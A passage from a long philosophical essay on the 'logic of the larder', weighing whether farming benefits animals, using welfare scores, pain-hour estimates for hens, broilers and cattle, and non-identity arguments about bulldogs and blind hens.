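The figures in the table above don't affect the narrower claim that farming is good for the pig itself. The pig's life contains the same food, warmth and pain whether or not voles would otherwise have lived in the barley field.

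But it matters whether the wild animals already exist. A vole that dies when a farmer clears its wood loses the rest of its life, which is an ordinary comparative harm. The voles that would have descended from it never exist, so they lose nothing. On the prior-existence view, only the harm to existing animals counts, and most of it happens when the land is first cleared. On the total view, the absence of later generations also counts, for as long as the farm remains.

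### Opportunity cost

Matheny and Chan's last argument is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, and it would apply even if meat did increase the number of animals. Buying meat uses money, land and feed, and there are far better ways to use them if the aim is to create animals with good lives. Someone who pays an extra £5 to eat pork instead of lentils could spend it on feeding mice, which need only a few grams of food a day, or put it towards buying land for wild animals.

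A defender's reply that people have to eat anyway, so the pigs are a free bonus, holds only if the pork costs no more than the alternative and needs no more land. Even among animal products, someone who wanted to create as many lives as possible would choose those that provide the least food per life. Ulrich's range of more than 100,000 to 1 suggests choosing farmed shrimp or something even smaller, certainly not beef. The buyer would also have to leave out any wild fish used as feed, because demand for them leads people to catch existing animals rather than breed new ones.

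Even if there are better ways to create animals than buying pork, eating pork could still be permissible. But Hanson says that our actions are more moral when they do more good for others. If that standard makes eating vegetables immoral, it also makes eating pork immoral whenever the same money would do more good elsewhere. In suggesting that paying a little more for meat from animals with better lives would be kind, Hanson also accepts that buying more ordinary meat may not be the best way to help animals.

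### If wild lives are bad

Matheny and Chan assumed that wild animals' lives are worth living. Many animal advocates doubt this, because most wild species have huge numbers of young that soon starve or get eaten. According to the EA Forum page, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in 2013 that if wild animals tend to have bad lives and a vegan diet leaves room for more of them, then a vegan diet increases the number of bad lives.

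Suppose that every animal-year, on the farm or in the wild, has a welfare of −1. For the broilers in the table, the farm adds 21.5 animal-years of misery but prevents 102, so it makes the world better by 80.5, even though every chicken on it has a life that is not worth living.

Shulman described this view as reviving the logic of the larder, but it needs different premises. Hanson wants farms because they create good lives, whereas on this view farms help by preventing bad ones, and the chickens only add to the misery. The opportunity cost of meat is a problem for this view too. If growing biofuel on the same land displaced as many wild animals, someone who accepted the view should prefer it, because it would not add any chickens.

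Shulman was agnostic about whether wild lives are good or bad. He noted that even short-lived animals spend most of their lives not dying, so a painful death needn't outweigh everything before it. He criticized advocates who thought wild lives were terrible but promoted veganism as a proven way to reduce suffering in the short term. Some of them answer that people who stop eating animals may later come to care about wild ones. This could be true, but it is a prediction about attitudes that counting the farm animals spared can't confirm. The EA Forum page reports that, partly for these reasons, some advocates prefer reforms such as humane slaughter, which don't depend on changing what people eat.

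More recent estimates include soil animals such as nematodes (tiny worms), mites and springtails. One estimate from the effective altruism movement is that eating 100 grams less chicken reduces the time chickens spend alive by 2.87 animal-days, but increases the time soil animals spend alive by more than 6 million animal-days, because less land is farmed. If these figures are right, the effect on chickens matters more only if a day of a chicken's life matters over two million times as much as a day of a nematode's. People who take this estimate seriously and guess that soil animals have bad lives conclude that eating chicken reduces suffering overall.

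This conclusion depends on three very uncertain judgements: whether nematodes and mites feel anything, whether their experiences are mostly good or mostly bad if they do, and how farming affects their numbers. Changing the second judgement reverses the conclusion. The effect of farming varies with the crop, the soil and what grew there before. Livestock emissions make it even harder to predict, because a warmer climate could increase wildlife in some places and reduce it in others.

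Even a small change in the number of insects could matter more than the chickens. Suppose a broiler eats 12 pounds of corn and a hectare yields 24,000 pounds a year. Feeding the bird then takes one two-thousandth of a hectare for a year. If a hectare has 10 million insects, that land supports 5,000 of them. If growing the corn changes insect numbers by 5%, raising the broiler for seven weeks adds or removes 250 insect-years, and we may not know which.

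Shulman suggested that we could give less weight to animals with smaller nervous systems. This greatly reduces the advantage of wild animals, though insects and other invertebrates are so numerous that they could still outweigh farm animals. If invertebrates feel nothing, the effect of meat on animal welfare under this weighting depends mainly on how farm animals live, because people have most of the nervous tissue among land vertebrates and farm animals have most of the rest.

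## Whether farm animals have lives worth living

Hanson thinks most farm animals have lives worth living, while Matheny and Chan think many probably don't. The larder argument works only if Hanson is right. The +6 given to the farmed pig in earlier examples was invented, and finding a real figure would mean adding up everything good and bad that the pig experiences.

### What someone would have to measure

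Yeates (2011), in *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, builds up the value of an animal's life from single experiences, such as pain or the pleasure of foraging. An animal usually has several experiences at once, and they interact. Fear can change how much attention it pays to pain, for example, and relief from pain can itself be pleasant. Together, these experiences make up the animal's welfare at that moment. The value of the whole life is the sum of these moments from the start of consciousness to death, including those during mutilations, illness, transport and the approach to slaughter.

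The sum also needs a zero point, which Yeates places at having no experiences at all. Nothing is good or bad for a pig under general anaesthetic, so that state is neutral for it. We can then ask whether a stretch of a pig's life was better for it than the same stretch spent unconscious. This avoids the dispute about whether a pig can be better off for existing, because the pig exists in both cases.

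The usual measures of welfare can help to rank farms, but they don't show whether an animal's life is worth living. TABLE, which publishes guides to debates about food, sorts these measures into physical signs of health, biological markers of feelings, and behaviour. If 4% of the hens die in one barn and 8% in another, the first barn is probably better, but the hens in both could have good lives or bad ones. The same is true of lameness rates. A lower level of the stress hormone cortisol suggests that an animal is less stressed, but no level marks the point where its good experiences equal its bad ones.

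Preference tests, in which an animal chooses between two conditions or works to reach something, show what the animal wants and how much. But a hen that chooses the larger of two cages may be miserable in both. Researchers can't easily offer her unconsciousness as a third option, and she wouldn't understand the choice if they did.

Removing a problem doesn't necessarily make an animal's welfare positive. Feeding a hungry pig ends its hunger for a while, but according to *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, this relief doesn't in itself create positive experience. A pig with no hunger, thirst or pain could still be bored all day.

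### The 2009 standard

The Farm Animal Welfare Council (2009), which advised the British government, proposed that farm animals should have a life worth living from their own point of view. According to UFAW's *Recent Reports and Comments*, the council recommended that every farm animal in Great Britain should reach this standard and a growing number should have a "good life". The council described a good life as one with a standard of living "substantially higher than any legal minimum" (quoted in Schaffer and Ray, 2015).

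The council defined a life worth living as the larder argument does, as one in which good experiences outweigh bad ones over the animal's lifetime. It also wanted the law to guarantee such a life to every animal on a farm that fully complied. But this was a goal, and the council had not shown that animals on law-abiding farms already had such lives. Yeates notes that someone would still have to work out how to check.

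The council also said that any pain must be "necessary, proportionate and minimal", conditions that don't follow from its definition. Yeates objects that an animal can suffer unnecessary pain and still have a positive balance if it has enough pleasure to outweigh the pain. A farmer who castrates a lamb without pain relief to save a little money treats it badly, even if its life goes well overall. The council was right to care about this, but we can't use a rule about how farmers should behave to judge whether an animal's life is worth living.

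### Norwood and Lusk's scores

In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), a book by the economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, Norwood scored the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to +10, with negative scores for lives not worth living. Knutsson (2013) reproduced the scores and published an email exchange in which Norwood explained them.

| Product | Animal raised for the product | Breeding animal |
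|---|---|---|
| Beef | +6 | +8 |
| Chicken meat | +3 | −4 |
| Milk | +4 | not scored |
| Veal | −8 | not scored |
| Pork, conventional | −2 | −7 |
| Pork, crate-free | −2 | −5 |
| Pork, with shelter and pasture | +4 | +4 |
| Eggs, caged hens | −8 | +3 |
| Eggs, cage-free hens | +2 | +3 |

Norwood told Knutsson that the scores were "little more than judgment calls". He gave the most weight to suffering that lasts for most of an animal's life, such as a sow's confinement in a crate too narrow to turn around in. Slaughter hardly affected the scores, because even a very painful death is soon over. He tried to score the average animal but thought he might have scored the typical one instead, because it is hard to include rare horrors when estimating an average in one's head. He also confirmed that the −7 for breeding chickens in the book's text should have been −4.

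The egg scores have a different problem, which is that they combine the hens' welfare with Norwood's disapproval of the industry. Egg producers kill male chicks soon after they hatch, and Norwood said he would have counted this against eggs even if the chicks felt nothing, because it seemed barbaric to him. He may be right about the practice, but a chick's painless death at one day old doesn't make a hen's life any worse.

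Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thought the scores far too optimistic. In *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (2009), written about a draft of the book, he said that he wouldn't want even a mildly pleasant life of 45 days if he had to endure slaughter at the end. He also asked how a beef animal that lives for 402 days could have only twice the total happiness of a chicken that lives for 42. If the scores describe an average day, the totals are 2,412 for the beef animal and 126 for the chicken, a ratio of about 19 to 1. Norwood later told Knutsson that he had tried to allow for how much of a short life transport takes up, but he couldn't say how much difference this had made.

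These numbers are convenient for economists modelling the value of adding animals, but they are one well-informed man's impressions. A panel of judges could reduce the influence of individual bias. In *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), a method for policy appraisal, 13 independent animal scientists scored welfare from 0 to 100 under various policies, using 12 criteria that included the animals' mental states and their experience from birth onwards.

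On this scale, 0 means extreme suffering and 100 means the highest achievable welfare. The neutral point lies at an unspecified score in between. A policy that raises the welfare of hens from 30 to 45 improves their lives, but both scores could be below neutral, or both above it. The panel's method suits a government comparing policies, but it can't settle the larder argument.

### Counting hours of pain

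The Welfare Footprint Institute has tried to estimate how long farm animals spend in pain, rather than rely on overall impressions. Alonso and Schuck-Paim's *Cumulative Pain* sets out the method. Researchers list the main harms on a type of farm, estimate how badly and for how long each one hurts, and multiply the duration by the share of animals affected. If a condition causes 10 hours of severe pain in 70% of birds, it adds 7 hours of severe pain to the average bird's total. "Pain" here includes any unpleasant feeling, such as hunger, fear or frustration.

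The Welfare Footprint Institute sorts pain into four levels of intensity. An animal can ignore Annoying pain most of the time and still enjoy itself. It is aware of Hurtful pain most of the time and is less inclined to play or explore, though it still eats. Disabling pain prevents all enjoyment. Animals don't normally tolerate Excruciating pain even for a few seconds, and many people would rather die than endure it.

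Under these definitions, an animal in Disabling pain is having no good experiences, so its welfare at that moment must be negative. But we can't infer from them how far below zero its welfare is, or how much pleasure at other times would make up for the pain.

For laying hens, the institute compared conventional cages, furnished cages and indoor aviaries. Conventional cages give each hen less space than a sheet of A4 paper, and furnished cages add some room, a nest and perches. The researchers counted pain from broken breastbones, pecking injuries, a common infection called egg peritonitis, transport, and being unable to do what hens are strongly motivated to do. According to *Welfare Footprint Project*, the average hen in an aviary spends 275 fewer hours in Disabling pain than one in a conventional cage, 2,313 fewer in Hurtful pain and 4,645 fewer in Annoying pain.

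Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* gives these reductions as 63%, 57% and 70%. That implies about 440 hours of Disabling pain in a conventional cage, 4,060 of Hurtful and 6,640 of Annoying, or more than 11,000 hours in total. But the laying period the institute studied lasts at most 60 weeks, or 10,080 hours. Pains from different causes must therefore overlap, so we can't calculate a hen's pleasant hours by subtracting this total from the length of her life.

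The estimates also depend on the judgement of whoever makes them. In Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists repeated four of the institute's estimates for chickens, and the institute's figures were consistently on the conservative side. The institute's latest work, *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, covers the birds' lives from hatchery to slaughter rather than only the laying period. More than 60 scientists contributed to the work, which analyses 140 kinds of experience in three production systems and includes breeding birds and male chicks.

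A list of harms, however long, leaves out pleasure, which also affects whether a life is worth living. In *Beyond Suffering*, Alonso and Schuck-Paim acknowledge that their project has concentrated on negative experiences. They propose counting hours of pleasure too, judging its intensity mainly by how absorbed an animal is in what it is doing. Without measuring pleasure in as much detail as pain, the studies can show that aviaries are better than cages but not that hens in aviaries have lives worth living.

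### The broiler chicken

Broilers are the hardest case to judge. Norwood gave them +3, but many animal advocates think their lives are miserable. According to Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment*, a typical broiler of a fast-growing breed gains about 61 grams a day and reaches its slaughter weight of 2.5 kilos at 42 days.

This growth causes many of the birds' problems. Deckers (2016) explains in *Animal (De)liberation* that the birds' bones have trouble supporting their weight, which leads to lameness, deformed legs, dislocated joints and fractures. They spend much of their time lying down and develop blisters and sores on their legs and feet. The Welfare Footprint Institute considers lameness the most serious problem for the average broiler. Sentient Media reports an estimate that heat stress causes an average of 20 hours of severe pain per bird. A few birds develop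 ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and those that die of it spend nearly 40 minutes in Excruciating pain.

The institute compared these birds with slower-growing ones kept under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards that food companies can adopt. The slower-growing birds take 56 days to reach the same weight. The institute estimates that the change prevents at least 33 hours of Disabling pain (a 66% reduction), 79 hours of Hurtful pain (24%) and 25 seconds of Excruciating pain (78%) per bird. The estimate for Hurtful pain is very uncertain, ranging from 260 hours less to 99 hours more. A 2025 article on the similar European Chicken Commitment also found at least 33 fewer hours of intense pain, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), but it used the same method, so it isn't independent confirmation.

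We can calculate from the percentages that a conventional broiler has about 50 hours of Disabling pain, 330 hours of Hurtful pain and 32 seconds of Excruciating pain. The last figure is an average over very different lives. If it all came from fatal ascites, about one bird in 75 would have 40 minutes of Excruciating pain and the others would have none.

To calculate a welfare total from these figures, suppose that a broiler is awake for 16 hours a day, that its pains don't overlap, and that every waking hour without Hurtful or worse pain is mildly comfortable and worth +1. A conventional bird then has 292 comfortable hours and a slower-growing one has 629. Suppose also that an hour of Hurtful pain is worth −0.5. The table shows how the total changes with the other weights.

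| Weights per hour | Conventional bird | Slower-growing bird |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling −2, Excruciating −100 | +26 | +470 |
| Disabling −5, Excruciating −100 | −124 | +419 |
| Disabling −2, Excruciating −10,000 | −62 | +451 |
| Disabling −2, Excruciating −100, comfortable hours worth 0 | −266 | −159 |

With the weights in the top row, the conventional bird has a life barely worth living. Its total becomes negative if an hour of Disabling pain cancels more than about two and a half hours of mild comfort, or if one second of Excruciating pain cancels more than about 50 minutes of comfort. No measurement of chickens has established either ratio, and thoughtful people disagree about similar trade-offs in their own lives.

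Tests of how hard a chicken will work to avoid hunger or pain could narrow the range. The institute recommends such tests for hunger in breeding birds. But they would measure only how much a bird dislikes something while it is happening. A bird that would give up anything to end a minute of agony might still have a good life overall.

The slower-growing bird's total is positive with all three sets of pain weights. It becomes negative only if the hours without serious pain are neutral instead of pleasant. The result for this bird therefore depends mostly on whether an ordinary hour in a shed is enjoyable, which the pain studies don't measure.

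Some people give extreme pain far more weight than it has in the table. In one estimate from the effective altruism movement, less than a second of Excruciating pain cancels out a whole day of fully healthy chicken life. On a scale where a fully healthy life is worth +1, the estimate puts hens at −1.79 in conventional cages, −1.09 in furnished cages and −0.80 in aviaries. These results depend heavily on the chosen weights, so they are no more objective than Norwood's, but their assumptions are easier to see.

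The broiler totals above leave out slaughter, and including it makes the choice of weights even more important. According to Deckers, workers hang chickens upside down by their feet and a conveyor draws their heads through electrified water, which fails to stun many of them properly. Suppose a badly stunned bird spends two minutes in Excruciating pain. At −100 an hour, this reduces its total by about 3, which fits Norwood's view that slaughter hardly matters. At −10,000 an hour, it reduces the total by 333, which is more than all the comfort in a conventional bird's life adds.

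The parents of these chickens have much worse lives. They share the genes for fast growth and would become too heavy to stay healthy and breed if they ate as much as they wanted, so farmers restrict their feed. The institute estimates that a female breeder spends at least 2,000 hours in Disabling pain and 4,170 hours in Hurtful pain from hunger alone. Norwood's rating of −4 is for these breeders.

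Norwood thought breeding birds made little difference to the total effect of eating chicken, because each one has so many offspring. But if a breeding hen has 150 chicks, her hunger amounts to over 13 hours of Disabling pain per chick, about a quarter as much as the chick's own. This counts against the claim that buying chicken makes the world better, but not against the claim that farming benefits the chick, because the hen's hunger doesn't make the chick's life any worse. The demand for chicken benefits the hen herself only if her life has enough good in it to outweigh months of hunger.

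Early slaughter could in theory protect broilers from the effects of their breeding. Yeates imagines birds that would start to suffer after 60 days but have lives worth living because farmers kill them after 32 generally pleasant days. Real fast-growing broilers, however, go lame before they reach slaughter age. They spend more time in pain than slower-growing birds, which live two weeks longer, so early slaughter doesn't spare them much suffering.

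### Cattle on pasture

Beef cattle are the best case for the larder argument. Norwood gave them +6 and the cows that bear them +8, the highest score in his table. A calf on pasture can graze, move about and lie down with other cattle, and it grows slowly enough for its legs to support its weight. Many American cattle spend their last months in crowded feedlots, where farmers fatten them on grain, so the argument is strongest for cattle that stay on pasture.

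These animals do suffer. Farmers castrate and dehorn many of them, often without pain relief, and separate calves from their mothers. On pasture they may also face flies, parasites, drought and cold. Norwood had never been impressed with how any part of the livestock industry transports animals.

But cattle have far more time in which good experiences can make up for bad ones. Suppose an animal spends its 402 days on pasture, awake for 16 hours a day, with 200 hours of Hurtful pain and 10 hours of Disabling pain. If each comfortable hour counts as +1 and pain is weighted as in the top row of the broiler table, the animal's total is about +6,100. Making Disabling pain count five times as much would reduce this only to about +6,000.

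These hours of pain are invented, and a sick animal could have many more. Very heavy weights for extreme pain can also change the result. At −10,000 an hour, about 37 minutes of Excruciating pain would cancel all the good in the animal's life. At −100,000 an hour, less than four minutes would be enough, and a botched slaughter could last that long. Someone who accepts that weight will doubt that even the best farms produce lives worth living, but they should also doubt that many human lives that end painfully are worth living.

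### What good farms can offer

Norwood's scores for pigs suggest how much a pig's welfare can depend on the farm. He gave conventional pigs −2 and pigs with shelter and pasture +4. Removing the sows' crates raised the sows' score from −7 to −5 but left their offspring at −2. He therefore judges that banning the worst equipment isn't enough and that the animals also need things to enjoy.

Faunalytics' *Measuring A “Good Life” For Farmed Animals* describes how a research team used scientific literature and expert opinion to draw up good-life frameworks for beef cattle, broilers and pigs. The frameworks cover comfort, pleasure, confidence, interest and health, and they reward farms for giving animals opportunities to play, learn and have good company. They therefore account for pleasure, which the pain studies neglect. But a framework that rewards farms for an opportunity can overestimate how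 much animals enjoy it, for example when a farmer provides a perch that few birds use.

Yeates gives an example of how averages can mislead. On an excellent free-range farm, the hens that go outside may have very good lives. Those that stay indoors face the same parasites and bullying without the pleasure of ranging, so their lives may be bad. In a well-run furnished cage, every hen might have a life just worth living. The free-range farm has the higher average, but only the cage would meet the 2009 standard, which applies to every animal. The comparison has some basis in fact. Deckers reports that hens in furnished cages have had lower death rates than hens in other systems, but show a more limited range of behaviour.

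A defender of the larder argument who claims that each animal benefits has to follow the 2009 standard, because a happy hen outside doesn't make life better for an unhappy hen in the barn. The free-range farm is better on the total view, but the defender can't use the hens' average welfare to show that each of them should be glad to have been born.

Conditions on ordinary farms may also be worse than published figures suggest. The Welfare Footprint Institute points out that most welfare research comes from northern Europe, where the law is stricter, and often from farms that volunteer. People who judge whether animals' lives are worth living have biases too. Yeates remarks that well-meaning farmers are unlikely to accept that their animals would be better off dead, while people who sympathise with animal rights may bring other values into their assessments.

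### How many animals live in each system

Most chickens don't live on good farms. In the United States, 62.9% of laying hens were in cages in April 2024, mainly conventional ones, according to Humane Society International's *Welfare Issues with Furnished Cages for Egg-Laying Hens* (2024). The rest lived in aviaries, in free-range systems or on pasture. In Canada, 34% of hens lived in furnished cages in the first half of 2023. The European Union phased out conventional cages in 2012 but still allows furnished ones.

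If we combine the American figures with Norwood's scores of −8 for caged hens and +2 for cage-free ones, the average hen scores about −4.3. Farmers would have to keep 80% of hens cage-free to bring the average up to zero.

Faunalytics' *Investigating U.S. Support For Broiler Chicken Welfare* reports that 98% of the 9 billion broiler chickens Americans slaughter each year are raised on factory farms. Faunalytics is part of the animal protection movement, and "factory farm" is a loose term, so the figure is less precise than it looks. But even if the share were much lower, most American chickens would still be conventional broilers.

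Cattle are more likely to live outdoors. As noted earlier, about 27% of the world's cattle and buffalo live entirely on pasture, and others spend part of their lives there. But chickens vastly outnumber them. The estimates in 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* imply that cattle make up only about 6% of the chickens, pigs and cattle on farms at any one time, and about one in 250 of those that people slaughter each year, so even if all cattle have lives worth living, most of these animals might not.

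## Harms an animal could not have existed without

A broiler chicken's pain comes partly from the shed it lives in and partly from its own body, which grows too fast for its legs to support. A farmer could have raised a slower-growing, healthier chicken, but that would have been a different chicken. A defender of the larder argument can therefore say that the fast-growing bird has no grounds for complaint about its body if its life is worth living, since it could not have existed with any other.

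The defence relies on the non-identity problem, which the case of the woman who conceives without waiting three months also raises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a similar case from Derek Parfit, in which a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she will give the child a bad start in life, though its life will still be worth living. If she waited several years, she would be a better mother, but she would have a different child.

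If we leave aside the effects on the girl and on other people, these four claims can't all be true:

- By having the child now, the girl makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- An act is wrong only if it harms someone.
- The girl acts wrongly.

Most philosophers who write about the problem accept that the girl makes nobody worse off, but they disagree about which of the other claims to reject.

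### The bulldog

The philosopher Clare Palmer (2012), in *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, describes a pedigree bulldog from a line of champions. The dog is likely to develop bad hips, cysts and skin disease, copes poorly with heat and may struggle to breathe. It will probably live between 4.6 and 6.7 years, several years less than the average mongrel. RSPCA Australia cites a study of pet dogs in which 40% of bulldogs, 46% of French bulldogs and 60% of pugs had moderately or severely obstructed airways. Palmer supposes that her bulldog nevertheless has a caring home, prompt treatment and a life worth living.

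Healthier parents would have had different puppies, so critics of pedigree breeding are wrong when they say, as they often do, that choosing such parents would have made this bulldog better off. But a defender of the breeder can't say that the bulldog would have been worse off if the breeder had chosen differently, any more than a pig is worse off if nobody breeds it.

So comparing the bulldog's life with her non-existence shows no loss to her either way. Breeding her could still have been wrong, because the comparison leaves out the healthier dog the breeder could have produced. It also relies on the assumption that struggling for breath is a harm only if the same dog could have breathed freely.

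Palmer gives an example in which this assumption leads to an odd result. A laboratory can breed mice with an inherited tendency to develop a cancer, or it can breed healthy mice and later give them a drug that causes the same cancer at the same age. The experiments are equally useful and the mice suffer equally. Only the drugged mice are worse off than they would otherwise have been, but it is hard to believe that this makes only the second method objectionable.

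She also imagines a breeder who sells dogs that die of an untreatable disease at about the age of two. The buyers are parents who know that their children will soon tire of a pet, and who would refuse a dog that lived longer. This isn't strictly a non-identity case, because no healthier dog would take the short-lived dog's place. That makes it closer to the larder argument, since people who buy pork similarly want a pig that farmers will slaughter young.

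### Blind chickens

Hens in large flocks sometimes peck one another badly, and even kill and eat one another. The philosopher Paul Thompson, in *…Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, discusses a strain of chickens, blind because of an accidental mutation, that seem to mind crowding less than other chickens. In a 2001 radio interview he called the idea of farming them a "real philosophical conundrum". Someone who cares only about how each bird fares should prefer the blind ones, but almost everybody he asked thought the idea horrendous. The same puzzle arises with any use of genetics that suits animals to crowded farms by dulling their senses or removing urges they can't act on there.

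The factual part of the case for blind hens has since weakened. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a single 1985 study, in which blind hens ate less, laid more eggs and had less damage to their feathers and combs than sighted ones. In later experiments with other blind strains, birds that were blind from hatching had trouble finding food, weighed less, walked in circles and bumped into things. As adults, they spent 8% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21% for sighted hens. In one experiment, nearly 30% of the blind chicks died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones. Heavy pecking among the sighted hens in the 1985 study may have made the blind ones look better off than they were.

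Even if a blind strain did fare better, Thompson's description of the choice would need correcting. Palmer, one of Sandøe's co-authors, had argued earlier that a hen bred to be blind has not lost anything, because she never had a sighted life ahead of her. The sighted hen a farmer could have raised instead would have been a different bird. On this argument, the breeder neither took away the blind hen's sight nor made her life in the barn easier. Feeding hens a chemical that blinded embryos already growing in their eggs would be different, because those chicks would otherwise have been able to see.

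The veterinary scientist John Webster objects to blind hens on other grounds. He thinks we should respect an animal's telos, its basic biological and psychological nature, even when ignoring it causes no distress. Sandøe and colleagues reply that a hen bred to be blind has a different telos from a sighted hen, so keeping her doesn't frustrate her telos. Bernard Rollin, whose work on telos Webster seems to draw on, saw nothing wrong with changing animals' natures if it made them happier and put no one else at risk. Webster could insist that a hen's proper nature is that of her wild ancestors, but he would have to explain why this matters if it makes no difference to the hen.

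Sandøe and colleagues conclude that if breeding blind hens improved welfare, and nothing better was available in the long run, there would be no reason to oppose it on farms that would keep hens anyway. They add that a blind flock could be better off than today's flocks and still be the wrong choice, because farmers who had one might stop looking for a better system.

Engineering chickens to feel less is of limited help to a defender of the larder argument, because it reduces their pleasures as well as their pains. A chicken that felt nothing would have no welfare, so bringing it into existence could not benefit it.

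### Breeding a healthier animal instead

Many philosophers respond to the non-identity problem by arguing that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one. Suppose the bulldog's life would have a total welfare of +30 and a mongrel puppy's +60. Breeding the bulldog is then the worse choice, even though it makes no dog worse off. Comparing welfare totals also explains why the two ways of giving mice cancer seem equally serious, since each produces the same amount of suffering.

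We can say this without adopting the total view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes narrower principles, on which we should create a better-off individual instead of a worse-off one when one would take the other's place. Such a principle gives nobody a reason to fill the world with barely happy dogs. It also doesn't depend on special mental capacities, so it applies to mice as it does to children if a mouse's life can go well or badly.

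The philosopher Daniel Burkett (2022) urges people not to buy bulldogs and pugs, because these dogs suffer "enormous harm" and much healthier dogs are readily available. The availability of healthier dogs is enough to support his conclusion, even if bulldogs and pugs suffer no harm in the comparative sense. The same reasoning applies to broilers, since a farmer who switches to slower-growing birds can produce the same amount of meat from about the same number of chickens, with much less pain.

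However, the principle doesn't apply when no other animal would take the first one's place. It gives no grounds for objecting to the breeder of short-lived dogs, whose customers would otherwise have no dog. Palmer notes that on the total view, breeding those dogs might even be a duty. Real bulldogs are probably a mixed case, because some buyers who couldn't get one would settle for a mongrel and others would go without. A critic of farming can use the principle to argue that farmers should breed sturdier pigs, but not that they should breed no pigs.

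Some philosophers try to defend the claim that somebody is worse off by using a description that different individuals could fit. Clark Wolf gives the example of a couple who leave their car to their fourth child, whoever that turns out to be. Similarly, a family could say that "our next dog" will be healthier if they choose a mongrel. Palmer objects that breeders want the features that cause the health problems, so any puppy they produce will have those problems. That objection applies to "our next bulldog", but "our next dog" could be a mongrel. Still, saying that the family's next dog will be healthier means only that they will own a healthier dog, not that choosing a bulldog makes any particular dog worse off.

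### Harm without a better alternative

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), Elizabeth Harman rejects the claim that harming someone means making them worse off. She argues that an act harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. On this account, breeding the bulldog harms her. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a swollen appendix also harms her, but he acts rightly because she would otherwise suffer more and die.

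A breeder might argue that the many good things in the bulldog's life compensate for the harms she suffers. Harman answers that the mongrel would have enjoyed similar benefits without similar harms. The bulldog's walks and meals don't justify her breathing trouble, because the breeder could have provided them for a dog that breathes easily.

Harman also argues that a larger benefit doesn't always justify a harm. She imagines a man whose imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp so deepened his understanding that his life went better overall than it otherwise would have. He doesn't wish it had never happened, but the Nazis still harmed him and acted wrongly. The larder argument depends on the balance of good and bad in an animal's life. If Harman is right, showing that the good outweighs the bad doesn't excuse whoever caused the bad.

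Harman tests her account on two cases. If Tammy conceives now, a temporary condition will make her child deaf, but she could have a hearing child by waiting two months. Patty's condition is permanent, so any child she conceives will be deaf. Harman thinks that both women harm their children by conceiving them, but that Tammy has a much weaker excuse. A bulldog breeder who could easily breed mongrels is like Tammy. The breeder of short-lived dogs is more like Patty, since his customers want no other kind.

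In cases like Patty's, Harman allows people to create someone who will suffer serious harm only if the alternative is in some way tragic. She is more lenient about the ordinary pains that every life includes, so having a healthy child is permissible. Her account can condemn breeding the short-lived dogs, because a fatal disease at age two is a serious harm and a family going without a dog is not a tragedy. It could also condemn breeding chickens that go lame, even if no other kind were profitable, because most people could eat something else. But a healthy beef calf inherits only ordinary pains, so Harman's reasoning gives little ground for objecting to its conception.

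In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman says the hard cases are choices about whether to create anyone at all, because nobody would receive similar benefits if we didn't create them. The larder argument is about such choices. Harman accepts that there is some reason to create a happy individual, which many philosophers deny, so she can't dismiss the good in a pig's life as irrelevant. Her objection depends on her claim that reasons against causing harm outweigh reasons to provide benefits, which she supports mainly with examples about people.

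Palmer mainly worries about how to identify a bad state. Harman suggests comparing an individual with the normal healthy state of its species. But dogs have no normal lifespan, since small breeds outlive large ones. If breeders sold enough short-lived dogs, dying at two would become normal, and breeding them would no longer count as a harm by Harman's standard. Farmers have already made fast growth normal among chickens raised for meat.

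This objection is weaker against Harman's claims about pain. Struggling to breathe is bad for a bulldog no matter how many other dogs do it, and a lame chicken is in pain even if the whole flock is lame. We need a species norm only for conditions that the animal might not experience as bad, such as a short life or blindness from hatching. Harman's case is therefore strong for bulldogs and broilers but much weaker for blind hens that live contentedly.

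Seana Shiffrin defends a related view with a story about a rich man who drops gold cubes from a plane onto an island because he has no other way to share his wealth. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him. She argues that we may injure someone without his consent to save him from a greater harm, as a rescuer might break a drowning man's arm, but not merely to give him something extra. Life is something extra, since nobody needs rescuing from non-existence. Shiffrin accepts that this makes even ordinary parenthood morally problematic.

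It is less clear how far this view applies to animals. Shiffrin understands harm as a serious conflict between a person's will and their experience or circumstances. A bulldog gasping for air surely wants to breathe, so she can be harmed in this way, but a hen that has always been blind presumably doesn't want to see. The requirement of consent is even harder to apply to animals. No being can consent to its own creation, but a child may later endorse or resent its parents' decision, which a bulldog cannot do. If causing harm without consent is wrong because it overrides a person's right to decide about their own life, the objection may not cover dogs, but it does cover them if the wrong is making the victim suffer for a benefit they didn't need.

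### Wrongs without harm

Other philosophers think an act can wrong someone without harming them. According to Harman, James Woodward argues that people made ill by our nuclear waste could complain that we had violated their rights, even if they owed their existence to the policy that produced the waste. Similarly, a dog might have a right not to be deliberately bred to be ill. David Boonin once suggested, in an article about animals, that it is arguably plausible that there is a right not to be conceived into a life that is wretched or not worth living. But he found it unclear who holds this right when people respect it and so no animal is conceived.

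Palmer doubts that anyone can have a right that could never be fulfilled. She points out that a person born with a genetic disease that will kill them at 30 may have a good life, and it is hard to say which of their rights their parents violated by conceiving them. Rights may also depend on an animal's mental capacities. Tom Regan gives rights to any "subject-of-a-life", which requires a fairly developed mind, so a chicken engineered to feel and understand very little might have none. This kind of theory would therefore offer an animal less protection the more a breeder dulled its mind.

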